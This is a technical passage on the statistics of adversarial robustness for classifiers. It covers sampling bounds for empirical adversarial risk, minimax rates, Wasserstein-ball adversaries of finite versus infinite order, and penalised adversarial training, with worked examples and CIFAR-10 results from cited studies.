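If the predictor is fixed before the test images are drawn, its worst-case losses on these images are independent draws of one random variable with expectation R(f; P, ε). By the law of large numbers, the empirical adversarial risk then converges to the adversarial risk as the number of images n grows. For the 0-1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the two differ by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 images, the difference is below 1.4 percentage points with probability at least 95%.

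The error rate under a fixed attack and the failure rate of a fixed verifier are averages of the same kind. For the network with certified training, sampling error widens the range by about 0.9 points on each side. The population adversarial risk is then between about 62.4% and 65.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the test images were not used to choose the network. Most of this range comes from sampling error rather than the gap between attack and proof.

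A leaderboard compares many networks on the same images, so the best score may be partly luck. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to 98 networks at once raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points, again assuming nobody tuned them on the test images. The increase is small because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of networks. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves a sharper bound for a classifier selected for having the lowest empirical adversarial risk on held-out data, if few inputs have nearly equal probabilities for both labels.

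### Predictors fitted to the data

The law of large numbers does not cover a predictor's risk on its own training data, because the predictor depends on those data. The remedy is a bound that holds for every predictor in a class F at once. If f̂ minimises the empirical adversarial risk over F, then for any g in F

R(f̂; P, ε) − R(g; P, ε) ≤ 2·sup { |R(f; P, ε) − R(f; Pₙ, ε)| : f in F }.

This follows because f̂ does at least as well as g on the sample, and each of the two risks differs from its sample version by at most the supremum.

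Enlarging F increases the supremum, but a small F may contain no good predictor. Liu and colleagues balance the two errors for ReLU networks in their Theorem 2. They keep the earlier conditions on inputs and labels, and also assume that the loss is continuous and changes at a bounded rate as the prediction changes. They compare the fitted network with the best predictor among the networks and the functions of smoothness α ≥ 1, where α is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. The theorem requires the fitted network to minimise the empirical adversarial risk exactly, which training with an imperfect attack does not guarantee.

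Let K be the cap on the product of the layers' norms. Up to logarithmic factors, the networks can approximate the smooth functions to within K^(−α/(d+1)). The main part of the sampling error is proportional to the width times the depth, divided by √n. If K grows like n^((d+1)/(2d+3α)) and the width times the depth grows like n^((2d+α)/(4d+6α)), both errors shrink like n^(−α/(2d+3α)). The excess adversarial risk is then at most of order

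n^(−α/(2d+3α)) + ε·n^(−(d+3α−1)/(2d+3α)),

with a logarithmic factor on the term without ε.

With d = 10 and α = 2, that term is n^(−1/13), so halving it takes 2¹³ = 8,192 times the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with the same α, halving the term would take 2³⁰⁷⁵ times the data. The theorem therefore cannot explain how well networks do after training on 50,000 images. Any explanation would have to use some structure in images that these assumptions leave out.

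For the squared loss, Liu and colleagues improve the rate to n^(−2α/(2d+5α)), so halving the term that shrinks at this rate takes about 181 times the data in the ten-dimensional example. But their bound also has a term ε·n^((d+1)/(2d+5α)), which grows with n unless ε shrinks fast enough. Their bound for the 0-1 loss keeps a term of order ε however large the sample is. It also requires the probability of label 1 to differ from 1/2 by at least a fixed amount at every input.

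### The best possible rates

An upper bound for one method leaves open whether another method could do better. The minimax rate settles this: it is the rate at which the best possible method reduces its risk on the hardest distribution in a given class. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, derive it for regression. They compare the prediction at the perturbed point with the true regression function f₀ at the original point, so their squared-error risk is

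E[ sup { |f̂(x′) − f₀(X)|² : x′ in B(X, ε) } ].

Let r be the greatest Euclidean distance that an input can move, which is ε√d for a cube. The minimax rate is

r^(2·min(1, α)) + n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

Peng and Yang assume that f₀ has smoothness α, that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the inputs have a density on the unit cube that is bounded above and away from zero.

The term with n is the ordinary rate without an attack. With d = 10 and α = 2, halving it takes about 11 times the data. The term with r does not shrink as n grows, because even if the predictor is f₀ itself, the adversary can move an input to a point where f₀ has a different value.

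An estimator with the best convergence rate for ordinary risk may do badly under attack. Peng and Yang describe an estimator on the unit interval that is badly wrong at about eⁿ equally spaced points. These points have probability zero and do not affect the ordinary risk, but an adversary with a budget of e^(−n) can reach one of them from any input. Their own estimator avoids this by fitting a polynomial on each cell of a grid whose cells have width at least of order r.

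Zhang and colleagues measure how far a classifier's adversarial risk, under perturbations in a Euclidean ball of radius r, exceeds the Bayes classifier's natural risk. This excess lies between (E₀ + B)/2 and E₀ + B, where E₀ is the classifier's excess natural risk and B is the probability that the ball around an input contains points with both predicted labels. For a fixed dimension d, the rates for cubes have the same order, because a cube with budget ε contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε and lies inside the one of radius ε√d.

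Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption about the density of the inputs as Peng and Yang. They also assume that the probability of label 1 is a function of smoothness α, and that it lies within t of 1/2 on a set of inputs with probability at most a constant times t^κ. If ακ < 1, the minimax rate is

n^(−α(1+κ)/(2α+d)) + r^(α(1+κ)/(α+1)).

If ακ > 1, the term with r equals r. When the smoothness differs between coordinates, the term with n depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, and the term with r depends on the roughest coordinate.

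The exponent of r comes from a trade-off between natural risk and exposure to attack. Suppose the more probable label changes within an interval of width h. A classifier that ignores the change has an excess natural risk of order h^(α+1), and one that follows it exposes inputs with total probability of order r to attack. These two quantities are equal when h is about r^(1/(α+1)). The condition on κ allows about h^(ακ−1) such intervals, and multiplying their number by r gives the term in the rate.

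The dilemma can prevent a single classifier from attaining both the best natural rate and the best adversarial rate. Zhang and colleagues give an example with d = 1, α = 1, κ = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2). The best excess adversarial risk is of order n^(−3/8), but methods with the best natural rate can achieve only n^(−1/3). This is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 at a million data points, up to constants.

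### A central limit theorem for the smallest risk

For a fixed predictor, the classical central limit theorem describes how the empirical adversarial risk fluctuates around the true one. The smallest empirical adversarial risk over all classifiers is harder to analyse, because the best classifier changes with the sample. Its average over samples is no larger than the smallest true risk, because the classifier is chosen to fit each sample.

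Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove a central limit theorem for this smallest risk. The difference between its value on a sample and the expectation of that value, multiplied by √n, converges to a Gaussian variable. Because of the bias, this expectation may differ from the population's smallest risk. A second theorem replaces the expectation with the population value, but it requires smoothing the sample and the population with the same noise.

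Neither theorem covers the l-infinity ball. Kim and Kwon replace the fixed budget with a continuous, strictly convex penalty on the distance moved, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p > 1. Their theorem also requires a dual problem to have a unique solution, which they prove for two classes with densities and connected supports, except in a degenerate case.

With a fixed budget, the smallest adversarial risk may not converge to the correct limit even when the data do. In one example, three equally likely classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary may move each point by up to 1 in the l1 norm. It can move all three to the origin, so the smallest risk is 2/3. If the third class is at (−1 − 1/n, 0) instead, the adversary can't move it to the same place as either of the others, and the smallest risk is 1/3 for every n. As n grows, the data converge to the original three points, but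 the smallest risk stays at 1/3 instead of approaching 2/3.

Kim and Kwon also show that, with the smoother penalty, the classifier that is best on the sample has an excess risk of at most a constant times the W₁ distance between the sample and the population. If the inputs have a finite third moment and d is at least 3, this bound shrinks on average like n^(−1/d). With d = 10, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data.

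## A budget on the average move: why the distance must be of infinite order

The W∞ ball limits how far an adversary may move each input. A Wasserstein ball of finite order p limits only the average of the p-th power of the distance moved, so an adversary who leaves most inputs alone can move a few very far. For some losses, this makes the worst-case risk infinite.

### The ball of order p

Let the ball of order p and radius ε around P consist of the distributions that some coupling reaches from P without changing any label, and with

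E[ ‖X − X′‖ᵖ ] ≤ εᵖ,

where X is the original input, X′ is the moved one, and the norm is the largest coordinate difference. Write Rₚ(f; P, ε) for the supremum of the natural risk of f over this ball.

A coupling that never moves an input farther than ε meets the condition for every p. The ball of order p therefore contains the W∞ ball of the same radius, and

R(f; P, ε) ≤ Rₚ(f; P, ε).

Khim and Loh conclude that robustness over a ball of finite order is stricter than adversarial robustness. Wₚ never decreases as p grows, so a ball of fixed radius can only shrink, and Rₚ never increases.

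All labels share one budget here, whereas Pydi and Jog give each label its own. The choice makes no difference at infinite order, but at finite order an adversary with a shared budget can use all of it on the label that is easiest to attack.

Suppose all the data are at 0, the classifier errs on every input at or above 1, and ε = 0.1. If each input can move at most ε, none can reach 1, so the adversarial risk is 0. A budget of order p instead limits the average p-th power of the distance moved to εᵖ. Moving a fraction q of the data to 1 makes that average q·1ᵖ = q, so the adversary can move a fraction εᵖ. This is 10% of the data for p = 1 and 1% for p = 2, and it tends to 0 as p → ∞. If the error region starts at distance r ≥ ε, the fraction is (ε/r)ᵖ.

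| Error region starts at | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.11 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 38.6% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 10% | 1% | less than 0.0001% | 0% |

Shrinking the ball of order p does not remove the difference. Any positive radius ρ below 1 lets a fraction ρᵖ of the data move to 1, and a radius of zero gives only the natural risk. So no ball of finite order reproduces the adversarial risk for every classifier.

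For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest coordinate difference between two images is at most 1. An adversary with ε = 8/255 can therefore replace 3.1% of the images with any other images if p = 1, and about 0.1% if p = 2.

### Where the adversary spends the budget

If inputs lie at different distances from the error region, the adversary's best strategy is to move the nearest ones first until the budget runs out. Blanchet and Murthy derive worst-case probabilities of this kind in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016).

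In the earlier Gaussian example with 100 coordinates and the all-ones classifier, the natural risk is 2.3% and the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 is 15.9%. The per-input adversary can change the prediction only for inputs within 0.1 of the decision boundary. With a budget of order 2 and the same ε, the adversary leaves inputs in place if they are already misclassified or too far away, and uses the whole budget on the others. It can then move every input within about 0.206 of the boundary, and the risk is 52.5%. With order 1, that distance is about 0.246 and the risk is 67.6%.

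A general formula for linear classifiers on Gaussian data at order 2 appears in the work of Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. (As printed, its term with ε² is twice as large as their own dual formula implies.) They also quote an approximation for small budgets and smooth losses L:

Rₚ(f; P, ε) ≈ R(f; P) + ε·( E[ ‖∇ₓL(X, Y)‖₁^q ] )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

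At p = ∞, the factor after ε is the average size of the gradient. At p = 2, it is the root mean square, which gives more weight to inputs where the loss is steep. At p = 1, it is the steepest slope anywhere.

An attack of order 2 can use the same gradients. It moves each pixel in the direction that the one-step sign method would choose, but by an amount proportional to ‖∇ₓL‖₁. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, run a 20-step version against five networks from RobustBench, with a loss that leaves misclassified images untouched. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one network has an accuracy of 57.05% under a per-input attack and 42.99% under the attack of order 2. The network with the highest per-input accuracy drops from 70.92% to 53.16%. The group's earlier paper, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*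 (2023), found similar drops among RobustBench's top networks. As with any attack, these accuracies are only upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy.

Bai and colleagues then trained the five networks for up to 20 more passes over the data, using attacks of order 2. Accuracy under these attacks rose for all five. Per-input accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three originally trained with extra images. The additional training used only the original CIFAR-10 images, which may explain the drop.

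### Losses that grow with distance

With the 0-1 loss, the gap between the two risks is at most 1. For an unbounded loss it can be infinite. Let all the data be at 0, let the loss at x be x², and let p = 1. The adversarial risk is ε². An adversary with an average budget can move a fraction q of the data by ε/q, which uses exactly ε, and the risk becomes

q·(ε/q)² = ε²/q.

This risk grows without limit as q shrinks. If ε = 0.1, the adversarial risk is 0.01, but moving one input in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000 gives a risk of 100. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that under a W₁ budget, any loss that grows like distance to a power above 1 has infinite worst-case risk, however small the radius.

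For p = 2 the same adversary can move the fraction q only by ε/√q, and the risk is ε² for every q. In linear regression with squared loss, the residual r = y − w·x changes by at most ‖w‖₁ times the distance moved, so the triangle inequality for root mean squares gives

R₂(f; P, ε) = ( √E[r²] + ε‖w‖₁ )².

Equality holds because the adversary can move each input in proportion to its residual. Mehrabi and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for Euclidean distance. The middle term of the adversarial risk contains the mean absolute residual, while that of the order-2 risk contains the root mean square residual. For Gaussian residuals with variance 1 and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.4, the natural risk is 1, the adversarial risk is about 1.80 and the order-2 risk is 1.96.

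A Lipschitz loss keeps the risk finite at every order. If the loss changes by at most Lip(L) per unit of distance, then

Rₚ(f; P, ε) ≤ R(f; P) + ε·Lip(L),

because the average move is at most ε for every p ≥ 1. In the earlier example with the loss |x − 0.5|, the adversarial risk already equals this bound, so a budget of finite order adds nothing.

In other cases the bound is far above the adversarial risk. Suppose f(x) = x, all inputs are at 5 with label 1, and the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − x). With ε = 0.1 the adversarial risk is 0, since no input can fall below 4.9. For p = 1, moving a small fraction q of the inputs down by ε/q gives a risk of ε − 4q, which approaches 0.1 as q shrinks. Khim and Loh note more generally that the penalty from distributional robustness is too conservative when a good robust linear classifier exists. The example also has no worst distribution in the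 ball, even though the hinge loss is continuous. Every moved input has a loss smaller than the distance it moved, so the average loss stays below 0.1.

### Paying for distance

Instead of a budget, one can give the adversary a price. The adversary may choose any distribution but pays λ times the average p-th power of the move. The resulting risk is

E[ sup over x′ of { L(x′, Y) − λ‖x′ − X‖ᵖ } ].

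This penalised version is due, in adversarial training, to Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. It is easier to compute because the adversary can treat each input separately once the price is fixed. A duality theorem links it to the budget:

Rₚ(f; P, ε) = the infimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λεᵖ + the penalised risk at λ }.

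In the example with an error region starting at 1, the expression in braces is λεᵖ + max(0, 1 − λ). Its minimum is at λ = 1 and equals εᵖ, as before. But the adversary moves nothing when λ > 1 and everything when λ < 1, and at λ = 1 moving any fraction is equally good. So no value of λ by itself makes the adversary move just 10% of the data. Bai and colleagues raise this objection to training with a fixed λ, which may suit some budget but is not guaranteed to be close to the right value for the intended one.

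Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most G per unit of Euclidean distance. If the penalty is λ times the squared Euclidean distance and λ > G/2, the penalised loss is strictly concave in x′, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions for this reason, since a ReLU network has kinks and therefore no finite G.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object that for real networks such a penalty coefficient is so large that the moved points stay close to the data and the penalised risk is close to the natural risk. They therefore study smaller coefficients, where the penalised loss has several peaks and separate searches may end at poor ones. They rely mainly on the fact that, under the best attack map, exchanging destinations among the inputs cannot reduce the total squared distance. If it could, the adversary would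 produce the same shifted distribution with a smaller total penalty.

Separate gradient searches can violate this property. In one of their examples, searches from (−1, 1) and (1, −1) end near (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the two destinations lowers the total to 28.0 and leaves the loss unchanged. A per-input budget gives no reason to make this swap, because it doesn't penalize distance within the ball.

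Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. One alternates gradient ascent with a step that can move each input to the best destination found for any input in its batch. The other represents the attack map as the gradient of a convex neural network, which guarantees the property. They compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with each method. They ran AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 per image, so its figures are not comparable with those for an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

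| Training method | Unperturbed | AutoAttack | Common corruptions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | 81.92% | not listed |
| Per-input budget | 90.05% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 659 s |
| Penalty, separate searches | 90.08% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 1,320 s |
| Penalty, shared destinations | 91.39% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 3,612 s |
| Penalty, convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 4,037 s |

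The penalty alone doesn't explain the gains, since with separate searches it does slightly worse than a per-input budget. The improvement comes with the better search, which makes training take five to six times as long as with the per-input method.

A compromise between the two models penalises only the part of a move that exceeds ε. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove that the worst-case risk on a sample approaches its population value for transport costs of this kind, under conditions on the loss and the class of predictors. If the penalty is λ times the square of the excess, the penalised loss at an input is at most Lip(L)²/(4λ) above the worst-case loss in its ε-ball. This gap shrinks to zero as λ grows, so the compromise recovers the per-input adversary for Lipschitz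 losses.

### Tampering and drift

A fixed limit per input suits an attacker who tampers with individual inputs and must keep each change small, for instance to avoid notice. An average budget would let the attacker change one photograph more by leaving another alone, even though this would not make the larger change any less visible.

An average budget is better suited to drift, in which the population changes between training and use. Li and colleagues use W₁ for this purpose. Suppose the inputs with one label come from two groups, one at 0 and one at 1, and their shares change from 50% each to 49% and 51%. One percent of the mass must move a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.01 and W₂ is 0.1, but W∞ is 1. A per-input budget below 1 excludes this small change in shares, although it allows every input to move a little in the worst direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also say that training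 against local perturbations does not protect against global shifts.

Still, drift is not chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses, so the worst case over a ball of finite order can greatly overstate the harm from an ordinary change in the population, particularly when the loss is unbounded.

### From one guarantee to the other

An upper bound on Rₚ is also an upper bound on the adversarial risk at the same ε. Sinha and colleagues use this on test data. For any penalty weight λ, the sum of λεᵖ and the penalised risk is an upper bound on both risks. The bound is valid only if the penalised losses are computed exactly or overestimated, which is why the concave case matters.

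A low adversarial risk at ε does not bound Rₚ at ε in a useful way, as the first example shows, but a low adversarial risk at a larger budget does. By Markov's inequality, an adversary of order p can move at most a fraction (ε/r)ᵖ of the inputs farther than r. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any r > ε, this gives

Rₚ(f; P, ε) ≤ R(f; P, r) + (ε/r)ᵖ.

In the Gaussian example, let p = 2 and ε = 0.01. The adversarial risk at r = 0.05 is 6.7%, so R₂ is at most 6.7% + 4% = 10.7%. The exact value of R₂ is about 8.4%.

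In the other direction, an adversary can apply a per-input attack with budget r to a random fraction (ε/r)ᵖ of the inputs. This stays within the budget of order p, so

Rₚ(f; P, ε) ≥ (ε/r)ᵖ·R(f; P, r).

Together, the two inequalities show that as p grows, Rₚ(f; P, ε) tends to the limit of the adversarial risk as the budget falls to ε from above. This limit equals R(f; P, ε) at all but countably many budgets. At the remaining budgets, it can differ from the adversarial risk. For example, if all the data are at 0, the error region is the interval (0.1, 1], and ε = 0.1, then the adversarial risk is 0 because no input can move past 0.1. But Rₚ is 1 for every finite p, because an adversary can leave an arbitrarily small fraction of the inputs in place and move the rest just past 0.1.
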